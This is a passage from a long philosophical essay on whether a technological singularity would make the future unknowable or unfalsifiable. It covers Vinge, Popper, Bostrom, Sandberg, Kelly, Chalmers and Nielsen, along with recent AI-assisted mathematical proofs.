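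Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see the singularity as a horizon, but he thought the word too weak. Human minds had been flexible enough to adapt to earlier technological horizons, but he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also suggests that the person who reaches it is still the same person. A child could be called an enhanced four-cell embryo, but Vinge thought that change too great for the metaphor. In his 1993 essay, he raised the same worry about immortality. A mind that never grew would eventually repeat itself like a tape loop, while one that grew enough might feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

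The embryo is an extreme example, because it has no memories or plans for the child to inherit. Growing from a child into an adult is also an enormous change, but most people count it as survival. Minds that split and merge are harder to judge than either, since several later beings might have an equal claim to be the original person. This weakens Moravec's reply to Vinge, because the being who keeps up with the progress and understands it may not be Moravec.

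### Whether mathematicians could follow the AI proofs

The AI proofs of autumn 2026 provide a small test, because some of them settled questions that had stumped specialists for decades. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing.

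Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction. To judge that, she must have understood enough of it to compare it with the constructions she knew. So at least one specialist could partly follow an idea that people in her field had failed to discover.

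In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), Terence Tao describes two results about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, joined by Matei Coiculescu on one of the results, used AI heavily to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. Because human specialists helped find these proofs, the results are weaker evidence about whether people could understand work that a machine had done alone.

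Computers can check all three proofs even if no person understands them. The clearest example is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read it. Many of those lines are probably routine steps that a mathematician would skip, and specialists might need only a good account of the main ideas. Length alone also doesn't make a proof superhuman. Human mathematicians took about 15,000 pages to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, and very few people have ever understood the whole argument.

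The number of results may become a problem before their depth does. OpenAI's October release contained at least 372 solutions. If a specialist needs a week to understand each one, two hundred specialists could get through them in about two weeks. With a thousand times as many results, the same people would need about 36 years, and their understanding could fairly be called obsolete in Sullivan's sense.

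These proofs are a weak test of Vinge's claim, because people had already asked all of the questions in their own concepts and the models had learned mathematics largely from human writing. A formal proof also consists of small steps that anyone with the right training can check, so superhuman work is probably easier to follow in mathematics than almost anywhere else. The proofs give no evidence about what it would be like to be a mind that splits and merges. Vinge would have a stronger case if specialists spent years on a correct proof, with an AI to answer their questions, and still could not see why the theorem was true. The proofs of autumn 2026 are only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether any of them will be that hard to understand.

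## Whether humans could predict a superhuman world

People can sometimes predict what a smarter mind will achieve even if they could not follow an explanation of how. Most chess players know that a good program will beat them, but hardly any could predict its moves.

### Moves and results

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument has four steps:

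1. Suppose Deep Blue's programmers could predict every move it would make.
2. They could then make those moves themselves and play as well as Deep Blue.
3. None of them could play that well.
4. So they could not predict every move.

Deep Blue's programmers could not confidently predict its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to beat nearly everyone. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of less confidence about a clever agent's exact actions and more confidence about the result.

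The article illustrates the idea with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the spectator's odds. The spectator then has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably means it saw something good that the spectator missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. People's beliefs about a clever agent therefore include more than the odds of its next action.

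The four-step argument proves less than it may seem. A weak chess player can often foresee a single move by a stronger opponent, such as an obvious recapture, and anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no opponent can be superhuman at it. The argument also works only where the hard part is choosing what to do. For example, a spectator who couldn't keep up with a sprinter can still predict exactly where the sprinter will run.

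The prediction that Deep Blue will win also depends on special features of chess. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it will not knock over the board. Outside chess, nobody has a complete list of the possible actions. The prediction also depends on Deep Blue having a weaker opponent. If it plays its equal, knowing that both programs play to win does not help anyone guess which one will. In a world of many superhuman minds with conflicting aims, humans might be unable to predict either what those minds would do or what would result.

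### Tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument against predicting the future in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book attacking theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of history. According to a 1959 review, *Historical Laws*, his main argument was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

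Popper thought the second premise was convincing in itself because, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a future piece of knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. For example, someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made much of the discovery.

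Popper's argument resembles the chess argument, in which anyone who could predict a move could also have found it, but it does not require a cleverer opponent. It applies to a scientist's own next idea, and it applied in 1957 as much as it would after a singularity. It therefore cannot show that the singularity would make the future unpredictable in a way that ordinary progress does not.

Popper's conclusion is also too broad. People can often predict that a certain kind of discovery will come without knowing what it will contain. Engineers forecast the number of transistors on a chip for decades without knowing how their successors would fit them in. Terence Tao foresaw that AI systems would work through thousands of mathematical conjectures, even though he did not know the proofs. Discoveries are also not the only influence on history, though they are a strong one. Astronomers can date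 eclipses centuries ahead, whatever anyone discovers in the meantime.

### Why speed shortens foresight

Faster change is a better reason to treat the singularity as a special case. AI Impacts uses a simple model of pinball to show how forecasts fail. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk, and nobody can predict where the ball will go next.

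The forecast is limited to 12 bounces, so it lasts 12 seconds if the ball bounces once a second and 1.2 seconds if it bounces ten times a second.

Suppose forecasts about society are useful until the world has changed as much as it now does in ten years. If the pace of change rises tenfold, forecasts will be useful for only one year. At 100 times the present pace, they will be useful for about five weeks, and at 3,650 times, for one day. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they used to, forecasts about them are already useful for only half as long.

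Greater intelligence would not remove this limit, so superhuman minds would also be unable to foresee parts of their own world. Predicting 12 seconds of the faster game would mean predicting 120 bounces, which would require a starting measurement about 10^75 times more precise. AI Impacts argues in another post that chaos limits some predictions however intelligent the forecaster is. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who makes a similar point about forecasting in general, that beyond a certain time more computing power does not help "because uncertainty dominates".

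If growth is hyperbolic, forecasts reach less and less far into the future. For example, if each doubling of an economy takes half as long as the one before, and forecasters can always see three doublings ahead, the length of time they can foresee halves with each doubling.

| Time left until the curve becomes infinite | How far ahead forecasters can see |
|---|---|
| 46 years | 40 years |
| 4 years | 3.5 years |
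| 16 days | 14 days |
| 2 days | 42 hours |

These forecasters can always see seven eighths of the way to the point where growth becomes infinite, and never past it. This is an exact version of the "prediction horizon", one of nine meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg lists. A 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog treats Vinge's claim of this kind as the original one. But Vinge did not mean that anything would become infinite, and without a vertical asymptote there isn't necessarily a date that forecasts can't reach beyond. Under exponential growth, the range of forecasts stays constant. If hyperbolic growth levels off, the range grows again once the fastest change has passed.

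In an October 2000 message, Sandberg called the singularity a receding horizon, as Michael Lorrey had in the 1998 debate, but added that "close to it time distances will be very short".

Some forecasts don't get worse as more change piles up, though all these examples assume that they do. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose position is hard to predict an hour into a journey, but who will certainly have arrived after five hours. Similarly, nobody can predict where a pinball will be after 12 bounces, but it will end up at the bottom of the table.

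### Limits that would still apply

In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky denied that people had any such fixed points. He argued that their ordinary assumptions rest on evolution, the large-scale laws of physics or the game theory of mortal beings, and that none of these would survive the singularity. Other participants thought some would.

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that people can often show what a future technology will not do without knowing how it works. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think nobody ever will. In 1982 two groups of researchers, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, found that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

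Nielsen also gave an example from computing, the Succinct Circuit Value problem. A short description specifies an enormous circuit, and the task is to work out the circuit's output. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary program can do this efficiently in every case. Nielsen said the proof also covered quantum computers, but no one had established that at the time.

He hoped that solving the open problems of computer science would reveal more limits of this kind. One question he named was whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If not, no ordinary program could solve all such problems quickly, however clever its designer.

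Vinge accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could reach. But those examples depend on present physics being right about the cases in question. Also, even with a proof that no program works efficiently in every case, one might still do so in all the cases anybody cares about.

The bigger weakness is that these limits exclude very little. Sandberg cites a bound of around 10^43 bits on the information that one kilogram of matter could hold in a space about a metre across. A large hard drive holds about 10^14 bits. Knowing the bound does not help anyone guess what superhuman minds would store within that range. Nielsen himself was unsure whether people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

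### Values, competition and expansion

Bostrom thought people could predict much more, because superhuman minds would have aims and the power to achieve them. In a July 1997 message, he suggested that the higher-order desires of influential people in the society that built the first superintelligence would determine everything that happened afterwards within a growing sphere centred on the Earth. A higher-order desire is a wish about what to want, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. Bostrom's message referred readers to *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), which proposes a new type of philosophy aimed at prediction.

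In the debate a year later he called this the track hypothesis. Influential people at the time might plausibly hold only a fairly small number of values. Each value would lead the world towards one final state, with as much as possible of whatever people with that value want. Once the world was on a track towards one of these states, it would stay on it until it got there.

The hypothesis assumes that the makers succeed in passing on their values. Bostrom thought they would unless someone made a serious mistake. If avoiding that mistake is the hardest part of the job, the makers' values are little help in predicting the result. At the time, Yudkowsky instead expected superintelligent minds to work out the ultimate good for themselves, and he thought it dangerous to program an AI with arbitrary goals.

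Bostrom also acknowledged that even if people knew a superintelligence's goal was to maximize pleasure in the universe, they might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would do so.

In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney credits Hanson with reasoning from basic principles of selection and evolution, an approach that does not depend on anyone's values. The general idea is that if minds copy themselves and compete, the kinds that leave the most copies become the most common, whatever they think about. Suppose two kinds start with equal numbers, and one doubles every year while the other doubles every two years. After 20 years, the first outnumbers the second by about a thousand to one.

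This works only if there are many competitors, if copies resemble their originals, and if no authority limits copying. Yudkowsky asked whether superhuman minds would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would be more than one. Bostrom also suspected there might not be several independent competitors, but he agreed that if there were, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Vinge's merging and splitting minds make it harder to say what counts as a copy, but this is a smaller problem, since bacteria swap genes freely and still evolve.

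The two approaches conflict. Bostrom's tracks work only if the first values last, while unrestrained competition would replace them with whatever values spread best. A forecaster would have to know which situation applied before using either approach.

Both do, however, support Bostrom's prediction that superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. A single dominant mind could use more matter and energy for almost any goal. Among competing minds, those that spread would come to outnumber those that did not. Arbital makes the related point that someone who found superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

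Some superhuman minds might not want to expand. Nielsen remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman, despite his intelligence, never ran for President, and Vinge suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But expansion would require only one mind with the ambition and the means.

A more serious difficulty for Bostrom's prediction of expansion is that nobody has seen any other civilisation expanding. Bostrom used the prediction to argue against Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations that had passed through a singularity would be too strange for humans to interact with. The lack of sightings is no surprise if technological civilisations are extremely rare, but if they are common, either most of them die out early or the prediction is wrong.

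### Whether there would be any reason to steer

Bostrom also objected on practical grounds to the claim that the world after the singularity is completely unpredictable. If nobody can know anything about that world, nobody can know how present actions will affect it, so people would have no reason to try to make it turn out well.

This argument is useful for testing whether people really believe the future is unpredictable, but it does not show that they are wrong, because a discouraging belief can still be true. Anyone who campaigns for one way of building superhuman machines over another must think they know something about the results. But people who are content with the present could want to postpone a singularity even if they could predict nothing about what followed.

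Improving the odds of a good outcome requires much less knowledge than confidently forecasting the outcome. If a precaution raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, the outcome is about as uncertain as before, but with billions of lives at stake the precaution could be well worth taking. People would still need some knowledge to tell whether the precaution raised the chance or lowered it.

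Predictability is a matter of degree. Nielsen considers an event somewhat predictable if people have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Bostrom uses a broader definition, under which an event is also somewhat predictable if people can rule out even one scenario or show that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another.

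Total ignorance is hard to express in numbers. Someone who knows nothing about the future might give humanity's survival and its extinction a 50% chance each. If the same person lists three kinds of survival and one kind of extinction and treats all four as equally likely, the chance of survival rises to 75%, even though only the list has changed. Anyone who prefers one list to another is relying on some knowledge of the subject.

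Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, argued that planners can manage without prediction and called predictability "irrelevant". They recommended learning from experience, watching the present closely and building institutions that can adapt in time. Bostrom replied that each of these relies on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and people have to predict which institutions will adapt well.

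Adapting also takes time. If the transition lasted 100 hours, a committee that met once a month would probably not meet until it was over. The faster the change, the more the outcome depends on decisions that people make beforehand, when they have the least information.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell considered a similar problem in the nineteenth century. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his examples of "singular points", among them a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark that sets a great forest alight. On a watershed between two valleys, a tiny deviation determines which valley an object falls into, so prediction becomes impossible. Transpolitica concludes that people should act before the singularity passes beyond human influence. Maxwell's watershed supports this because a gentle push there can change the outcome, though choosing which way to push requires some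 knowledge of the two valleys.

### Sandberg's complaint

In a passage that the writer Damien Broderick quoted in the debate, Sandberg complained that many discussions end with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. This stops all further inquiry, he said, just as religious believers stop it by appealing to the will of God. He thought that calling that world "unknowable" also made people feel helpless, as though the singularity were destiny.

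Sandberg had some evidence for this. In August 1997 Yudkowsky, then one of the idea's keenest advocates, conceded on the Extropians' mailing list that Sandberg seemed to be right and that the singularity could lead to passivity. Sandberg recommended telling people that their choices would affect what kind of singularity they got. For example, a small elite might leave everyone else behind, all minds might merge into one, or many new kinds of beings might appear.

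Three years later another participant reported that most of his friends had given up trying to predict their own lives or what technology would be available, even a year or two ahead. Sandberg answered that they were giving up their rationality, because an unpredictable future makes planning more important.

Sandberg's complaint is about the effects of a belief, so it cannot show that the belief is false. Some lines of inquiry should end, such as attempts to predict a pinball's hundredth bounce. But AI Impacts can say which forecast fails, after how many bounces and why, and people can still predict that the ball will reach the bottom. Vinge never offered a comparable calculation for the singularity, so Sandberg was right to object when people used the word to end a discussion.

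Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who did this. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He said that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

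## The charge that the singularity cannot be proved false

Sandberg objected to people who used the word "singularity" to end a discussion. Other critics think there is nothing to discuss, because no possible event could show the idea to be wrong. They usually appeal to Popper's test for separating science from everything else, which is better known than his argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

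### Popper's test

For Popper, a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with Einstein and Freud. Einstein's general relativity predicted how far the Sun would shift the apparent positions of stars near it, and his figure differed from Newton's. Arthur Eddington's measurement of the shift during a 1919 eclipse was therefore bound to contradict at least one of the two theories. Popper thought psychoanalysts took no such risk. A Freudian can blame a repressed desire when a man throws a child into the water to drown it, and can say that another man who dives in to save the child has turned the same desire to a better use. Because the theory fits both men, it could not have predicted what either would do.

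Whether a claim can be proved false also depends on its form. One black swan would refute "all swans are white", but nobody can refute "unicorns exist", because there could always be a unicorn somewhere nobody has looked. "A singularity will happen some day" can't be refuted either, because if none has happened by 2100, one could still happen in 2101. "A singularity will happen by 2030" has a deadline, so on 1 January 2031 people could say whether it was right, provided they agreed on what a singularity is.

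A claim that something exists is easier to test when a theory predicts the thing's properties. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, and their failure proved little until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted some of its properties. They then knew where to look, and in 1923 they found the element, hafnium, in zirconium ore.

Popper thought untestable claims could still be meaningful. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun made no refutable predictions at first, so Popper would not have counted it as scientific until later astronomers found ways to test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he also insisted people should agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. Believers in the singularity have rarely done this.

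### Whether the word means anything definite

In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that discussions of the singularity broke up into lists of possibilities, so no single view got enough criticism for progress. Limiting the debate to Vinge's concept did not help, because Hanson concluded that Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

The sentence Hanson was left with gives no date and does not say how big the changes would be. But it would still be false if machines surpassed people at every intellectual task and life then went on much as before for fifty years.

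The other participants gave Hanson further reason to complain. Looking at the same world, Sullivan thought the singularity had already happened, Lorrey thought nobody would ever reach it, and Yudkowsky thought humanity had passed the point of no return in 1996. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference saying that a gentle version had taken place centuries earlier. In 2026 some people announced that it had just arrived. Most of this disagreement is about what the word means. Yudkowsky made fun of the disagreement in a parody of the Bible, in which each man sees the singularity in terms of his own profession, so an economist sees one more economic revolution.

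The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, applies the charge to runaway AI. He argues that without clear criteria for when it has begun, nobody can declare a prediction about it wrong: "That which is not definable cannot be falsifiable." He adds that the vagueness suits journalists who want readers, researchers who want grants and companies that want a higher share price.

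But a vague prediction can still be clearly wrong. Baldness has no exact definition, but a prediction that a man will be bald by fifty is wrong if he has a full head of hair at that age. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century, and in January 2001 it was clear, even without a sharper definition, that none did.

Vagueness is a bigger problem when something has partly happened, so deBoer's charge is stronger now than it would have been in 2001. AI systems can prove theorems that defeated specialists for decades, but they cannot yet do months of research alone. Tyler expected this kind of confusion in *The Singularity is Nonsense*. He argues that nobody will ever be able to name the date on which the singularity occurred, because people differ widely in intelligence and machines are far ahead of them at some things and far behind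 at others. He prefers Good's term "intelligence explosion". However, a claim that something happened can be tested without an exact date. Historians cannot name the year the Industrial Revolution began, but they agree that it happened and that it had not happened by 1500.

Some writers have also been more precise than Vinge. Thorstad describes a break in history after which people's fate depends largely on how they deal with artificial agents, and he found the hypothesis definite enough to argue against at length.

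Philosophers can turn the charge of vagueness into a trilemma in which the word "singularity" is literal, metaphorical or nonsense. Taken literally, it refers to a quantity becoming infinite, which happens in equations but probably never in nature. As a metaphor, it refers to a technological transformation of human life, and the evidence for that is growth data that a logistic curve fits as well as an exponential. If the word is nonsense, claims about the singularity are pseudoscience. The conclusion is that people should stop using the word in all three cases.

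As the trilemma holds, a literal infinity is a poor prediction. Science 2.0's *Singularity* rejects infinite singularities because nobody could verify one, not because anyone has disproved them. An instrument can only show a finite number. But an infinity predicted for a specific date, such as the infinite population that the 1960 curve gave for late 2026, is easy to refute, because the quantity only has to be finite on that date. The literal option also leaves out the case that matters most to the one-day claim, in which growth is hyperbolic for a while and then levels off.

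The argument against the metaphor rests on confusing a lack of evidence with a lack of testability. Suppose progress follows a logistic curve, but someone projects its early exponential growth forward. Five early doubling times before the midpoint, the projection is only 3% too high, and few historical records are precise enough to show the difference. By five doubling times after the midpoint, it is 33 times too high. So even if today's data cannot distinguish the two curves, later data will. Vinge's own metaphor was also about the failure of models and did not depend on exponential growth.

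Calling the word "singularity" meaningless goes too far. A meaningless sentence cannot be false, so anyone who says that the singularity will probably not happen accepts that the word means something.

### A date that keeps moving

Shermer's *In the Year 9595* (2012) predicted that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be". People often make such jokes about technologies that never seem to arrive. The serious charge behind them is that no failed prediction will ever count against believers if they can always postpone the date.

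A forecaster could consistently say for decades that the singularity is "ten years away". If there is always an even chance of a singularity in the next ten years, then "even odds within ten years" is the right forecast every year until it happens, as it would be for the decay of a radioactive atom with a half-life of ten years. But under that assumption, the chance of going fifty years without a singularity is only one in 32, so a forecaster who has given the same odds for half a century should have begun to doubt them.

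Popper distinguished between good and bad ways to rescue a theory. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws, proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it must be. In 1846 they found Neptune. Popper thought that when capitalism failed to collapse, Marxists blamed counter-revolutionaries without saying what people should expect to see next. Similarly, a forecaster who only changes the date of the singularity has not made a new prediction that can fail, but could make one by explaining that chips have improved more slowly than expected and saying what the slower rate implies for the next five years.

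*The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay by the writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, argues that the predicted date of the singularity is bound to move. Exponential growth has no special point, so people who plot it up to their own time always see it shoot upwards at the end. Kelly cites the journalist Kevin Drum, who noticed that Kurzweil's chart of milestones stopped thirty years before the present. When Drum extended the line, the singularity appeared to be happening now. Kelly thinks Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and reached the same conclusion about his own time. He concludes that a singularity that is always near is "meaningless".

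In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis is logarithmic. He said the chart was only meant to show that change had sped up. This largely concedes Kelly's point that nobody can read a date from such a chart.

Kurzweil had a better reply about the effects of growth. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, once grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in a few years, and only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million at the same rate and transformed the world. If the number of computers doubled every year from 10 million, it would exceed the world's population within ten years. So an exponential curve can cross a level that matters for some other reason, even though no point on the curve is special in itself.

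Kelly's argument therefore works against anyone who dates the singularity by the shape of an exponential curve, but not against a prediction about a fixed threshold, such as the first machine that can design better machines than people can, because that threshold does not move as engineers approach it.

Kelly also argues that people living through such a transition would not notice it. He imagines a caveman who announces to his friends that they are all talking, and they ask whether he has been drinking. Kelly expects life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary and the change to become visible only afterwards. A hard takeoff of the kind Vinge described, completed within 100 hours, would refute that prediction, so Kelly can hardly call the singularity meaningless.

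Lorrey's version cannot be proved false, because he never predicted that anyone would reach the singularity by some date. In 1998 he wrote that it is "ALWAYS in the future" and that people will never reach it because their understanding grows as they approach. He suggested that, to some people living without modern technology, users of the early internet were already beyond it.

Lorrey's idea still has content. A sailor never reaches the horizon, but one whose eyes are two metres above the water can calculate that it is about five kilometres away. Similarly, people could measure how far ahead their forecasts remain useful and whether that distance is changing. But Lorrey is describing a permanent feature of how people see the future. Vinge was predicting an event and rejected the word "horizon" for it, so he cannot use Lorrey's defence.

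### A future that rules nothing out

The unknowability claim has a different problem, which is that no outcome can count against the theory if every model fails after the singularity. Superhuman machines might fill the galaxy or sit in silence, and in either case a believer could say that their reasons are beyond human understanding, much as the Freudian could explain both the drowning and the rescue. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* observes that if Vinge's opaque wall hides the future, each vision of it "becomes as good as any other". In the 1998 debate, Mitchell Porter joked that he had found out what would happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, a method no worse than any other if nobody can know anything about the aftermath.

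The claim that nothing can be known about what follows the singularity conflicts with the claim that progress will keep accelerating until one day matches all earlier history. A growth curve that extends past the arrival of superhuman machines is a model of what follows. A believer can keep both claims only by weakening one. Kurzweil weakens the claim that nothing can be known. He thinks it is difficult to see past the singularity, but that people can still make meaningful statements about what lies beyond it.

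Vinge seemed to leave himself another way to avoid being proved wrong. In his 1998 reply he listed three cases for planning purposes: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and a "null" case, in which the singularity does not happen "or is not recognizable". If a singularity can happen without anyone recognising it, the absence of any upheaval is no evidence that one has not happened.

But Vinge, on his own list, put a singularity that nobody recognises in the same category as no singularity at all. On this reading, his claim is easier to refute, because a singularity has to be recognisable to count. He did not say how long people should wait before concluding that none has happened, and if Kelly is right that such changes are visible only in retrospect, they might have to wait a long time.

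The claim that nothing about the aftermath can be predicted also looks self-defeating, because it is a prediction about the aftermath. There is no contradiction if the claim is only about what people can forecast, just as saying that nobody can predict the winning number in a fair lottery does not predict the number.

In this form the claim can be tested. Suppose people write down answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about the world after the singularity, chosen so that each answer is equally likely to be right by chance. If they are only guessing, they should get about 50 right and will very rarely get more than 65. If they get 80 right, the claim is false. The questions would have to concern things that superhuman minds could change, because events such as eclipses are predictable anyway, and someone would have to survive to mark the answers. The claim of complete unpredictability therefore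 rules out systematic success at forecasting, though it rules out no particular outcome. However, nobody can carry out the test before the singularity, which is when people need the answer.

Vinge's milder claim is that progress will be "qualitatively less understandable". Nobody can test that claim in this way without a standard for understanding, and he never gave one.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

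Many critics compare the singularity to a religious belief. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the best-known version of the comparison to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Some evangelical Christians believe that at the Rapture, Jesus will carry believers up to heaven without their dying. Kelly finds the parallels very close, since both events are expected soon and promise repaired bodies and everlasting life. In an essay for Reactor (2008), the novelist Jo Walton agrees with MacLeod's character and complains of an "almost religious faith" in the singularity, which she thinks has made other science-fiction writers afraid to write about spaceships and aliens.

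The comparison to the Rapture fits some versions of the singularity much better than others. Kurzweil expected people to live long enough to become immortal, but Vinge's 1993 essay predicted the end of the human era, which is hard to see as salvation. Kelly points out that superhuman machines would not guarantee immortality, since people might be unable to move their minds into new bodies, or might not want to. MacLeod's joke is also a little misleading about his own novel, in which the Rapture he jokes about does happen.

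In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci argues that the belief in transcendently intelligent computers and mind uploading comes historically from Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. He adds that people in Japan commonly approach robots and AI differently.

Even if Geraci is right about where the belief came from, its origin does not show whether it is true. Popper would have agreed. He approved of Einstein's remark that no logical path leads to the laws of nature, only intuition, and he accepted that myths had helped people understand the world. A belief's appeal does not show whether it is true either. A sick man may badly want a new drug to work, but his doctors learn whether it does from a trial.

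The origin of a belief can still affect how much its popularity should count. If people who grew up with stories of the Last Judgement would find the singularity convincing whatever the evidence, their agreement is very weak evidence about machines. This doesn't weaken Good's and Chalmers's arguments. The comparison with religion is most useful as a warning that people who badly want something to happen are more likely to make excuses when it doesn't.

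The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord makes a more careful charge. He argues that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who believe something on faith without adequate support from reason or evidence. He does not conclude that they are wrong about the future. A commenter in the forum discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* objects that Bringsjord also says there are arguments for the singularity and sets out to debunk them, and wonders whether he knows what a fideist is. The objection is fair, because someone who offers a bad argument is still offering an argument and can learn that it is bad. Bringsjord's charge may fit people who repeat a date because Kurzweil gave it, but it doesn't fit Chalmers, who listed his premises and defended each one.

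Bringsjord has also tried to show that one of those premises must be false. An ordinary computer can carry out any calculation that Turing's imaginary machine can. Mathematicians have described machines that could do things no Turing machine can, and Bringsjord argues that ordinary computers could never create one. He concludes that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. He also believes that human minds already belong to this more powerful class, so AI could not even catch up with them.

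In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers gives four answers:

1. Mice, apes and Einstein could all belong to the ordinary class, so it may have plenty of room for minds cleverer than Einstein's.
2. A computer that could manipulate the physical world might build a more powerful machine out of natural processes that no computer can imitate.
3. There is little reason to think that human minds belong to the more powerful class.
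4. If they do, engineers could presumably use whatever natural process makes them so powerful.

The first answer is enough to defeat the main argument, because nobody has shown that Einstein was close to the limit of what an ordinary computer could do. The exchange also counts against the charge that the singularity is immune to criticism, because a theorem about computers could refute one of Chalmers's premises only if that premise had a definite meaning.

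### Testing the parts separately

Chalmers divided his argument into premises so that anyone who rejected its conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. By his count, seven of the 26 commentaries on his article came from wholehearted sceptics, but only three of those dealt with the premises in detail.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if each generation of machines improves less than the one before, intelligence may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had already required each generation to gain at least some fixed amount. This answers the logical point but leaves open whether real machines will meet that requirement. Researchers could investigate this by recording the gain from one generation to the next. If the gains kept shrinking towards zero, Chalmers's premise would be in serious doubt long before anyone could say whether there would be a singularity.

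Chalmers also predicts superintelligence within centuries "absent defeaters", which is a large exception. He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Without further limits, his prediction comes close to saying that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. He does name disasters, resource shortages and lack of interest as the main defeaters. The exception would resemble the astronomers' unseen planet if people could independently confirm a defeater, such as a war or a chip shortage, but it would resemble the Marxists' counter-revolutionaries if defenders inferred one only from the absence of superintelligence.

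Assigning probabilities is another way to make the claim more precise. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), Michael Nielsen, who took part in the 1998 debate, divides the claim into three steps and gives the lowest and highest probabilities he thinks a reasonable person could defend for each.

| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Computers reach human intelligence within 100 years | 10% | 90% |
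| If so, they rapidly make themselves far more intelligent | 10% | 90% |
| If so, they change the world beyond recognition | 20% | 90% |
| All three | 0.2% | 73% |

Nielsen thinks it takes considerable effort to defend giving the first step a probability of 1% or 99%. Anyone who gives either figure is implying that they understand human thought and its relation to computers better than anybody did in 2011. Nielsen cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

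Nielsen's floor of 0.2% is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how many steps the claim is divided into. If a sceptic divided the same claim into six steps and gave each the lowest probability of 10%, the overall probability would be one in a million. Nielsen's argument against extreme confidence in any single step is better than his final range.

A probability doesn't rule out any outcome. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster may just have been unlucky. But people can score a long series of such forecasts. One common method counts the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the gap between the probability and the result. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 10% forecast scores 0.01. A lower average is better. A singularity could happen only once, so nobody can build a record of forecasting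 it, but forecasters can build one on the steps along the way. Vinge's 1993 essay supports this approach, since he expected people to see "more symptoms" as time passed.

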